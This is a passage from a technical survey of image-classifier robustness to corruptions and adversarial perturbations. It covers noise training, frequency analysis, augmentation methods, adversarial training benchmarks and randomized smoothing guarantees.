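In these tests, the software corrupted each image in memory just before the network classified it. The published version of ImageNet-C stores the corrupted images as JPEG files, and the noise-trained network did far worse on those. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, it scored 57% on images corrupted in memory and 10% on the JPEG files. It classified one noisy picture as "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and as "submarine" with 52% confidence afterwards, although people can hardly see the difference.

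Averaged over the severities, training on noise improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise by 27 points when they were classified directly from memory, but by less than 4 when they were first saved as JPEG files. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores each block as a sum of wave patterns, rounding the strengths of the finer patterns more coarsely. The smaller gain is probably because the noise in neighbouring pixels was independent in training but is no longer independent after compression. The same training raised accuracy on JPEG compression without noise from 56.2% to 63.6%, so robustness to each perturbation separately did not give robustness to noise followed by compression.

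Noise training also looks less harmful when tested on the compressed ImageNet-C files. In the thickest fog, it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on the files, compared with 11 points on images perturbed in memory. ImageNet-C scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if both papers used the files or both perturbed the images in memory. CIFAR-10-C, the version for small pictures, is uncompressed and doesn't have this problem.

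### Low and high frequencies

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains the gains and losses in terms of spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, and a pattern's frequency is the number of times it goes from light to dark and back across the picture. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, while high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. In the row of pixel values 1 3 1 3 7 9 7 9, the rise from about 2 to about 8 is mostly low-frequency, and the alternation between neighbours is the highest frequency the row can hold.

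Photographs have most of their strength at low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it drowns out the fine patterns first. Blur removes fine patterns, and fog mainly adds a smooth haze. Lower contrast pulls each pixel value x towards the picture's mean m, by a factor c below 1:

$$x'=m+c\,(x-m),\qquad x'-x=-(1-c)(x-m)$$

The change is a scaled copy of the picture, apart from the mean, so it has the same mix of frequencies as the picture, mostly low ones.

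The formula for recovering a signal from noisy pixels shows why noise training shifts a network towards low frequencies. The best linear estimate keeps 99% of a broad pattern with 100 times the variance of the noise, but only 9% of a fine pattern with a tenth of the noise's variance. Ordinary training gives a network no such reason to avoid fine patterns, which are informative. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy exceeded 50% when only high frequencies were left, in patterns almost invisible to people, and 30% when only simple blobs of colour were left.

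To test sensitivity to each frequency, researchers added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 pictures, with an L2 norm of 4, and recorded the error rate. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on noise or on adversarial examples were much more accurate at high frequencies and slightly less accurate at the very lowest. Random noise filtered to a narrow frequency band gave the same result. When that noise was in the lowest band, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two.

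They also put a fixed filter in front of a network to remove fine detail, without using any noisy training pictures. The full results for CIFAR-10 are in the appendix to *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*:

| Corruption | Ordinary | Trained on noise | Fine detail filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 91.6% |
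| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% |
| Changed contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% |

The filter that removes high frequencies moved accuracy in the same direction as noise training on all five corruptions. On ImageNet, a filter that removes low frequencies raised accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% in fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% under changed contrast, but lowered it on Gaussian noise. These results are good evidence that the frequencies a network relies on cause much of the trade-off.

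### Where the frequency account fails

Frequency does not fully explain which perturbations a network learns to handle. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on "fog noise", random noise whose average strength at every frequency matches that of the fog corruption. The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves but much less robust to the fog corruption itself. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the thinnest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest.

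A network seems able to learn to ignore high frequencies, which carry fine detail, with little loss of accuracy, but it can't ignore low frequencies, which make up most of the picture. The average strength of a perturbation at each frequency also leaves out how the waves line up with one another and with the picture, so fog noise and fog look different even though their average strengths match.

### Leaving a perturbation out of training

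Geirhos and colleagues found almost no transfer even between two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Their network trained only on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to the guessing rate of 6.25% on uniform noise, and vice versa. Training on eight distortions at once helped little. When they left out only uniform noise or only salt-and-pepper noise, accuracy on the missing one was 11 to 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it.

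Mu and Gilmer ran a similar test on MNIST with their 31 perturbations. Training on 30 of them raised average accuracy on the held-out one from 90.4% to 91.7%. Training on all 31 raised the average to 98.0%, so most of the gain came from training on the test perturbation itself.

The results on CIFAR-10 are very different. The appendix by Yin and colleagues has a column labelled "all-but-one", which presumably reports accuracy on each corruption after training on the others. Average accuracy over the 13 corruptions it covers is 91.9%, compared with 76.4% for ordinary training, probably because many of these corruptions closely resemble others in the set. Training without shot noise still includes speckle and impulse noise, and accuracy on shot noise rises from 67.7% to 93.4%. No other corruption in the set closely resembles fog, and accuracy on fog rises only from 90.0% to 90.6%.

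The MNIST set also contains related noises and blurs, along with inverted brightness, a stripe through the digit, and pictures reduced to outlines. Training on the other perturbations does little to prepare a classifier for these last three. An average over such a set can hide large gains on some perturbations and losses on others.

### Tuned noise and adversarial noise

Rusak and colleagues found more transfer from noise training than the earlier studies had. Training with their best Gaussian noise raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the ImageNet-C files, excluding the three noise corruptions, from 42.3% to 47.1%. They point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise, and that Ford and colleagues added noise to every picture, while they added it to half.

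The clean half seems to matter. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with noise on all of the pictures or on half of them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 80.5% with noise on all and 85.0% with noise on half. The network that had received only noisy pictures, with σ = 0.05, had its lowest loss at slightly weaker noise than that and a higher loss on clean pictures. It had adapted to one strength of noise as well as to one type. (The half-noisy network they compared it with had σ = 0.1, so the share of clean pictures may not account for the whole difference.)

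Rusak and colleagues then replaced Gaussian noise with noise learned by a second network, the generator. The generator takes a random number for each pixel and transforms it in the way that most increases the classifier's loss. It receives no information about the picture or neighbouring pixels, so the noise is still independent from pixel to pixel, but with a different distribution. The software scales the noise to a fixed L2 size. The median L2 size at which this noise caused an ordinary ResNet-50 to make an error was 16, compared with 39 for Gaussian noise.

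In adversarial noise training, the classifier and the generator take turns to learn. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets the generator's current noise, and 20% gets noise from its earlier versions, so that the classifier keeps its robustness to those. From time to time, a new generator starts from scratch. Afterwards, the median length of Gaussian noise needed to cause an error was 137, nearly twice the 75 for a classifier trained on Gaussian noise. The gains on other corruptions were much smaller:

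| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Adversarial noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Correlated adversarial noise and stylised pictures | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

Learning the noise added only 0.6 points on corruptions other than noise. The fourth row uses a generator that can link neighbouring pixels, which helped with snow. It also adds photographs repainted in the style of artworks. AugMix, which uses no noise, does about as well outside the noise group and is more accurate on clean images.

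### Does adversarial training help with corruptions?

Studies of ordinary adversarial training, which searches for a separate harmful perturbation for each picture, disagree about corruptions. In the table, the limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel value during training:

| Study | Pictures | Limit | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 76.3% | 80.9% |
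| Kireev and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 74.5% | 73.8% |
| Kireev and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 74.5% | 82.7% |
| Kireev and colleagues | 100 ImageNet categories | tuned | 47.5% | 47.7% |
| Rusak and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | not tuned | 39.2% | 29.1% |

On MNIST-C, Mu and Gilmer found that three adversarially trained networks made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors as the ordinary one.

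Perturbation size explains much of the disagreement. Training with a larger limit on perturbation size lowers clean accuracy more, and accuracy on corrupted pictures falls with it. Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained with a limit of 1/255, lost less than 2 points of clean accuracy. Rusak and colleagues tested an ImageNet network from earlier work on attackers. Its clean accuracy was 60.5%, about 15 points below an ordinary network's. Its accuracy on corrupted pictures was 48% of its clean accuracy, compared with 52% for the ordinary network. The loss of clean accuracy therefore explains most, but not all, of its poor accuracy on corrupted pictures.

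The benefit also depends on the dataset. Even with a tuned limit, adversarial training barely helped on the 100 ImageNet categories, where the best version, which limited L2 size, reached 48.4%. On MNIST, thresholding the pixels protects against small changes but fails when a corruption such as fog raises the whole background above the threshold. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference between the two CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 to the use of different networks and training settings.

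Tuned L2 adversarial training improved average accuracy on all four groups of CIFAR-10 corruptions, while training with Gaussian noise lowered it on the weather and digital groups. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to the range of perturbation sizes each method covers. Noise of a fixed strength nearly always changes an image by the same distance, so it does little to constrain the network at smaller distances, whereas the adversarial search covers every distance up to its limit. When perturbations are tiny, both methods amount to penalising steep slopes in the loss, but penalising them directly helped much less than either method. Accuracy on fog and contrast still fell under every method they compared.

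### Mixing many alterations

Training on a varied set of alterations avoids much of this trade-off. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a mixture of image operations that had been tuned for clean accuracy. They removed its brightness and contrast operations because the CIFAR-10-C benchmark contains both. Average accuracy on the benchmark rose from 77% to 86%. Accuracy improved on 14 of the 15 corruptions, including contrast, where it rose from 82% to 95%, but fell from 73% to 71% on pixelation.

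*AugMix* (2019) addresses two problems with such mixtures. Networks tend to memorise a fixed set of alterations, and applying many operations in sequence soon ruins the picture. AugMix varies the alterations by running several short chains of random operations on the same picture, then takes a weighted average of the results. If three chains turn a pixel into 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, and the random weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixed pixel is 0.59. Each result contributes only part of the final picture, so the object usually stays recognisable. The network then trains on these mixed copies with the consistency loss described earlier.

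*PRIME* (2021) starts from a general mathematical model of corruptions and creates training images using a few basic transformations that fit the model. It outperformed the other standalone methods of its time on existing benchmarks. Tests that removed parts of the method showed that diversity among the transformations was essential, and the paper reports that AugMix lacks this diversity. Mixing was important to the success of both methods.

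### Similarity between training and test perturbations

A method that mixes several image operations can also do well because some of them resemble the test corruptions. AugMix excludes operations that appear in ImageNet-C, but Rusak and colleagues note that one it keeps, reducing the number of grey levels, produces images that look like ImageNet-C's JPEG corruption.

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* measures how closely training augmentations resemble test corruptions. It describes each transformation by the change it causes in a network's internal features, then finds how close an augmentation's samples come to a given corruption. Error on that corruption tends to be lower when the samples come closer. The paper also introduces ImageNet-C̄, ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, and several recent augmentation methods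 did markedly worse on them. The four extra corruptions that ImageNet-C provides for tuning also resemble its test set, so they don't solve this problem.

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, tested many methods on both kinds of corruption. These are their results on Tiny-ImageNet:

| Training | Clean | Standard corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
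|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 24.7% | 31.0% |
| AugMix | 62.4% | 36.1% | 34.0% |
| TrivialAugment | 68.0% | 39.6% | 37.4% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 68.3% | 30.3% | 38.2% |
| Synthetic pictures | 73.4% | 33.4% | 39.9% |
| Stylised synthetic pictures and TrivialAugment | 73.1% | 49.3% | 44.7% |

AugMix gained 11.5 points on the standard corruptions but only 3 on the dissimilar ones. Mixup, which averages two pictures and their labels, combined with CutMix did better than AugMix on the dissimilar corruptions and worse on the standard ones. Part of its advantage on the dissimilar corruptions comes from higher accuracy on clean images. The gain from noise training also depends on how similar the test corruptions are to those used in training. On CIFAR-100, adding noise to a method that erases random patches raised accuracy by 13.6 points on the standard corruptions and by 3.6 on the dissimilar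 ones, even though the training used none of the benchmark's noise types.

Overlap between training and test perturbations doesn't always explain robustness. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) trained a classifier to find products with missing or extra parts, then darkened or zoomed out many of the test pictures. They scored it by how often it ranked a faulty product above a good one. With darkened and zoomed-out pictures in training, the score fell from 94.9% on clean pictures to 94.1%. Without them, it fell almost as much, from 93.2% to 92.5%. Two leading detectors that compare each product with normal examples fell from above 96% to below 70%, so here how the detector makes its decision mattered more than the overlap.

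### Stylised synthetic pictures

The last row of the Tiny-ImageNet table is the method that Siedel and colleagues propose. They take pictures from a generative model and give many of them the texture of a randomly chosen painting. A network converts both the picture and the painting into features, and the software rescales each feature channel c of the picture to the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the painting's channel s:

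$$c'=\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s)$$

If a channel has the values 1 and 3 in the picture, and mean 10 and standard deviation 4 in the painting, the new values are 6 and 14, which match the painting's mean and standard deviation. A second network turns the features back into a picture. About half of the training pictures are synthetic, and TrivialAugment also applies one random operation at a random strength.

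Stylising synthetic pictures makes them less realistic by the usual measure, on which lower scores are better. For CIFAR-100, stylising half of them worsened the score from 3.3 to 13.1, yet accuracy on corrupted pictures was highest when about half were stylised. Siedel and colleagues think that generated pictures have good shapes but slightly wrong textures, and that replacing the textures makes the network learn from the shapes.

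The method has the best scores in the table on both kinds of corruption, but it still gains more on the standard ones (25 points) than on the others (14 points). Its advantage is smaller on easier datasets, and on CIFAR-10 an older combination of noise, mixing and AugMix scored higher on the standard corruptions (92.4%) than stylised synthetic pictures did (91.4%). The results are slightly inflated because they are the best of three training runs, and all the tests used small-image datasets. Stylising also makes each pass through the training set take more than twice as long.

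### Robust pathways inside the network

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, change the network's filters instead of adding altered training pictures. They call the computation that leads from the input to one feature map a pathway, and score it by how much its output z changes relative to the change in the picture x:

$$\frac{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert}{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert}$$

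where the hats mark the corrupted versions. A low score means a robust pathway. In a ResNet-18, the share of robust pathways fell with depth. When they switched off half of the pathways in the first stage, corruption cost the network less accuracy if the robust half remained.

One method compares outputs for clean and corrupted pictures during the first few epochs of training and keeps the most robust half of the early filters. It replaces the other half with flipped or transposed copies of the filters it kept, with their channels shuffled, before ordinary training continues. This adds almost no training time. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.7%, well below what Rusak and colleagues achieved with noise. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

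The benefit again depended on the test. Adding the method to AugMix lowered mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 72.8 to 68.1 but raised it on ImageNet-C̄ from 74.8 to 75.4. Yang and colleagues also tried the method on networks that label every pixel of a street scene. One, Mask2Former, gained 6.3 points on artificially corrupted scenes but lost 0.2 on photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Of the six networks they tested on the real photographs, two improved by more than a point and the other four hardly changed.

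## Does augmentation protect against a deliberate attacker?

Training on random perturbations gives only limited protection against an attacker. It lowers a classifier's average error, but an attacker needs just one perturbation that works. Adversarial training, which searches for harmful perturbations during training, protects much better. One adversarially trained network from 2025 classifies 75% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8/255, compared with 0% for a network with ordinary training.

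Ordinary augmentation seems to add little to adversarial training, but adding millions of generated pictures has raised worst-case accuracy a great deal.

### Average error and worst-case error

Suppose the decision boundary near a CIFAR-10 picture is flat. For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, the flip formula gives these error rates:

| Boundary distance | Error rate in noise | Expected errors in 10 million noisy copies |
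|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 227,500 |
| 0.3 | 0.135% | 13,500 |
| 0.4 | 0.003% | 317 |
| 0.5 | 0.00003% | 3 |

Ford and colleagues trained their networks for 200 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, so each network processed ten million noisy copies. If every picture were 0.5 away from the boundary, about three of those copies would be misclassified. Yet an attacker could find an error just over 0.5 away from every picture.

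Moving the boundary from 0.4 to 0.5 raises accuracy in this noise by only 0.003 percentage points, but it stops every attack with an L2 size between those two distances. Average accuracy is therefore almost useless for telling whether a network has made this last improvement.

The penalty that noise training puts on steep scores, described earlier, can still push the boundary outwards when the network makes no errors. But the loss on correctly classified pictures is already small, so this effect weakens as the boundary moves further away.

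The gap between random and chosen perturbations is just as large when the limit applies to each pixel value. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture goes up or down by 8/255 at random. The changes mostly cancel, and the picture typically moves about 0.03 towards or away from a flat boundary. An attacker picks each sign so that every change moves the picture towards the boundary. If the components of the direction perpendicular to the boundary are roughly normally distributed, the picture moves about 1.39, or 44 times as far.

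If the boundary were flat and 1.39 away from the picture, noise would have to reach σ = 0.6 to cause a 1% error rate. The CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained and tested at σ = 0.25 already misclassified 38% of noisy pictures. So noise training would have to work far better than it does to stop this attacker, unless the boundary bends away from the picture.

### Noise training as a defence

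Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat proposed noise training as a defence against attacks in 2017. Ford and colleagues tested it with a 100-step search for harmful perturbations and found that it gave moderate protection, but less than adversarial training. Noise training did more to raise the noise level at which a CIFAR-10 network began to make errors, while adversarial training did more to increase the distance from an image to the nearest misclassified input.

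Ford and colleagues also tested several defences for ImageNet networks on images with Gaussian noise. Other researchers had already broken these defences, which included rounding pixel values to fewer levels, JPEG compression, noise removal and random resizing. None of them improved accuracy on the noisy images.

Rounding pixel values shows how such a defence can look successful. The rounded value stays constant as the original value changes, then jumps to the next level. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so a search that follows the slope has no direction to move in, even if an image the classifier gets wrong is close by. An attacker can get around this by computing the slope as if the rounding step weren't there.

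If a defence had moved a roughly flat boundary further away, errors in noise should have become rarer too. The noise check takes little compute, and failing it is a warning sign, though not proof that the defence doesn't work. The adversarially trained MNIST network described earlier would fail the check, even though it does resist small changes to each pixel.

### How adversarial training works

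Noise training looks for network weights w that make the average loss over random noise ε small:

$$\min_w\ \sum_i\ \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,L\big(f_w(x_i+\varepsilon),\,y_i\big)$$

Here f_w is the network, and xᵢ and yᵢ are a training picture and its label. Adversarial training replaces the average with a maximum over all perturbations δ up to a limit r:

$$\min_w\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le r}\,L\big(f_w(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

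The two-pixel linear classifier from earlier has weights 0.3 and −0.4 and a score gap of 0.1. Random noise leaves the average gap at 0.1. If each pixel can change by at most 0.1, the worst perturbation lowers the first pixel by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, which reduces the gap by 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07, to 0.03. Adversarial training computes the loss at this smaller gap.

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a neural network, so the software searches for it, usually with projected gradient descent. This method computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, moves each value a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and brings any value that has passed the limit back to it. It then repeats these steps from the new pixel values.

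Each step of the search needs about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with a ten-step search takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 3 to 30 times.

A one-step search is much cheaper, but it can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares one-step methods on CIFAR-10. One of them adds random noise to the picture before taking the step. These are the resulting worst-case accuracies:

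| Limit per pixel value | One step | Noise, then one step |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.7% | 73.1% |
| 4/255 | 61.6% | 59.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 41.7% |
| 10/255 | 0.0% | 22.5% |

At 8/255, the network trained without noise had 84.9% clean accuracy but no resistance to a strong attack. It had learned to handle the perturbations that the one-step search produces, but not worse ones within the same limit. Random noise probably prevents this by making those perturbations less predictable. Adding noise slightly lowers worst-case accuracy at small limits, and at 8/255 it lowered clean accuracy to 74.7%.

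Wang and colleagues use a one-step search for most of training and a three-step search for a short final stage. On ImageNet, this gave 52.5% accuracy under attack, the same as using three steps throughout, and took half the computation.

### What augmentation adds to adversarial training

Adversarial training on a small dataset leads to robust overfitting, the subject of *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). As training continues, accuracy keeps rising on attacked training images but starts to fall on attacked new images.

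One remedy is to stop training early. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) set aside 1,024 training images, attacked them after each pass through the training set, and kept the version of the network that did best on them.

Augmentation reduces overfitting in ordinary training, but scores on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for networks that resist attacks, suggest that it helps only a little against a deliberate attacker. Two networks on the leaderboard have the same design, WideResNet-70-16, and were both trained on extra real photographs. The first, from 2020, had a worst-case accuracy of 65.9%. The second, from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), used CutMix augmentation and reached 66.6%.

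Without extra pictures, a good augmentation recipe may mostly improve clean accuracy. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* and *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, both from 2022, each report results for a small and a large network of the same two designs. The networks from the augmentation paper were 5.5 and 3.4 points more accurate on clean pictures. Their worst-case accuracy was 1.4 points higher for the small network and 0.2 points lower for the large one. These comparisons aren't controlled, because the recipes differ in other ways.

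Generated pictures help much more. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), varied the share of generated pictures in training while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed. The pictures came from a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. The last column gives accuracy under a 40-step search:

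| Share of generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Generated images alone worked almost as well as the best mixture. Wu and colleagues had 50 million of them, a thousand times as many as CIFAR-10's training images, so the network had far less opportunity to memorise individual ones. Flips, shifts and pasted patches only alter the same 50,000 images, which may be why they help less. The effect could be unusually large here because transformers overfit small datasets easily.

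Results from different years show the same pattern. All the scores in this table are for a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The last row is from Wu and colleagues and the others are from RobustBench:

| Year | Generated pictures | Network | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | none | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
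| 2020 | none | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| 2020 | none | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2021 | 1 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 2023 | 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | 50 million | ViT-L | 95.8% | 75.0% |

Three of the rows use the same network design, and its worst-case accuracy rose by 13.6 points as the number of generated pictures grew from none to 50 million. Other parts of the training method also changed, including the quality of the generator. The 2024 network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, gained another three points, but it is larger and was trained on six times as many generated pictures.

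The 2025 network owes much of its score to longer training. After 2,000 passes, it scored 72.2%, and after 10,000 passes it reached 75.0%.

### Current worst-case accuracy

The leaderboard has changed little recently. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 network in first place for CIFAR-10, and Bunzel notes in *VanillaBench* (2026) that RobustBench's newest entries date from 2024. Wu and colleagues' result is higher than any on the leaderboard.

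They also trained a network against attacks of limited L2 size. It correctly classified 97.0% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test pictures and 86.1% under attacks of size 0.5. By comparison, the median distance from a picture to the decision boundary of an ordinary ResNet-50 is just over 0.1.

Tests on ImageNet usually let an attacker change each pixel value by up to 4/255. The highest accuracy under these attacks on RobustBench is 62.1%, with 78.8% on clean images. Wang and colleagues reached 71.0%, with 83.9% on clean images, by training a transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images. This took about 12 times as much computation as the best earlier network. The transformer also kept 70.4% accuracy under attacks with a total L2 size of up to 2, although its training covered only attacks limited per pixel value.

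More varied pictures helped even without longer training. Wang and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on the same number of examples, drawn from 13 million pictures instead of 1.3 million, and its accuracy under attack rose from 54.7% to 56.1%.

These scores come from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four searches. A picture counts as correct only if all four fail to find an error. Weaker tests can overstate robustness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, one network scored 51.3% under a 50-step search but 42.4% under AutoAttack.

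Even AutoAttack misses errors when a network's structure interferes with the search. RobustBench lists several corrections that followed from attacks designed for a particular network:

| Defence, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | Strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Setting small variations in internal features to zero | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Adding a layer based on differential equations | 71.3% | 64.2% |
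| Keeping only the strongest responses in each layer | 18.5% | 7.4% |

The first method also produced RobustBench's 62.1% on ImageNet, so a specially designed attack might lower that score too.

Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks with the published accuracy of ordinary networks of the same design. The adversarially trained networks scored lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These figures include many older networks, and the ordinary networks used different training recipes. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks lose less, partly because training on generated images raises clean accuracy as well as robustness.

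High worst-case accuracy also doesn't mean that a network divides pictures into categories as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two adversarially trained ImageNet networks classified differently with high confidence, for example as a lion and a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories.

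Each of the four networks used to make the pictures matched people's choices about half the time. Exactly one network in each pair could agree with any given answer, so the average had to be close to 50% and is not strong evidence that the networks differ from people. None of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest. A fairer test used 17 other adversarially trained networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

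### Adding noise when the network is in use

Another defence keeps adding random noise after training, whenever the network classifies a picture. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, took the idea from the cortex, where neurons respond differently each time to the same stimulus.

They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and measured how attacks changed the responses in its second layer. They then added noise to that layer and retrained the later ones. The noise was either independent for each response or shaped, meaning that it was strongest in the combinations of responses that attacks changed most. Both kinds had the same overall strength. The table shows accuracy when attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.16, or about 41 grey levels:

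| Attack | No noise | Independent noise | Shaped noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step along the slope | 16% | 35% | 50% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0% | 9% | 35% |
| AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size | 0% | 4% | 33% |
| Square Attack, which tries random changes | 6% | 59% | 75% |

Adversarial training protected better than shaped noise, with 74% accuracy compared with 57% under projected gradient descent with a limit of 0.1. Adding Gaussian noise directly to the image, during both training and use, generally worked better than shaped noise against weak and moderate attacks, but worse against strong ones. Stronger noise in the second layer also lowered accuracy on clean images.

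Some of the apparent protection may come from noise making errors harder to find without making them rarer. Square Attack keeps a random change if it raises the loss. When noise makes the loss vary from one try to the next, the attack will keep some useless changes and discard some harmful ones. This could explain why noise helped so much more against Square Attack than against AutoPGD.

Searches that follow the slope have a similar problem, because the slope also changes with each noise draw. An attacker can solve it by looking for a perturbation that raises the average loss over the noise:

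$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,L\big(f_w(x+\delta,\varepsilon),\,y\big)$$

The attacker can compute the slope for many noise draws and average the results before each step. Suppose the useful part of the slope has length 1, and each noise draw adds a random part of length 10 at right angles to it. A step along a single slope then makes about 10% of the progress of an equally long step in the useful direction. Averaging 100 slopes shrinks the random part to about 1, which raises this to about 71%.

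RobustBench doesn't accept networks with random components unless they come with a proof of robustness, because randomness often makes gradient-based attacks harder without making the network more robust. Preble and colleagues do not report averaging their attacks over the noise, so their accuracies are best read as upper limits. A stronger attack could reduce the advantage of shaped noise.

Randomness also gives an attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly more chances to succeed. If the classifier mislabels a perturbed picture on 20% of noise draws, an accuracy test counts it as correct 80% of the time, but an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

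## Can training with noise give a guarantee?

Noise can provide a guarantee if the software also adds it to each image it classifies. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most frequent answer. A theorem then gives an L2 distance within which no perturbation can change that answer. Training with noise does not provide a guarantee by itself, but it makes this distance large enough to be useful.

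The guarantees still cover only small perturbations. One well-documented ImageNet system has guaranteed correct answers on 71% of pictures for perturbations of L2 size up to 0.5, but on only about 30% for sizes up to 2. Similar guarantees exist for rotations and shifts.

### The theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give after Gaussian noise of strength σ has changed the picture. Let p_A be the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g's answer stays the same under every perturbation with an L2 size below

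$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, because 99% of draws from a standard normal distribution fall below 2.33.

The theorem also holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B. If σ = 0.25 and p_A is at least 0.99, the runner-up's probability is at most 0.01, so R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 0.58. A perturbation of this size could change one pixel value by 148 grey levels, or a thousand values by almost 5 each.

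Bounding the runner-up's probability by 1 − p_A simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This is cautious when the other answers are spread over many classes. With p_A = 0.6 and σ = 0.25, the simplified formula gives a radius of 0.06, but if the runner-up's probability is known to be at most 0.1, the full formula gives 0.19.

### Why a half-space is the worst case

If an attacker moves the picture x by δ, the noisy copies form a cloud around x + δ instead of x. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the guarantee works for any model because the clouds around nearby pictures overlap heavily. With σ = 0.25 and a move of 0.1, the two clouds share 84% of their probability.

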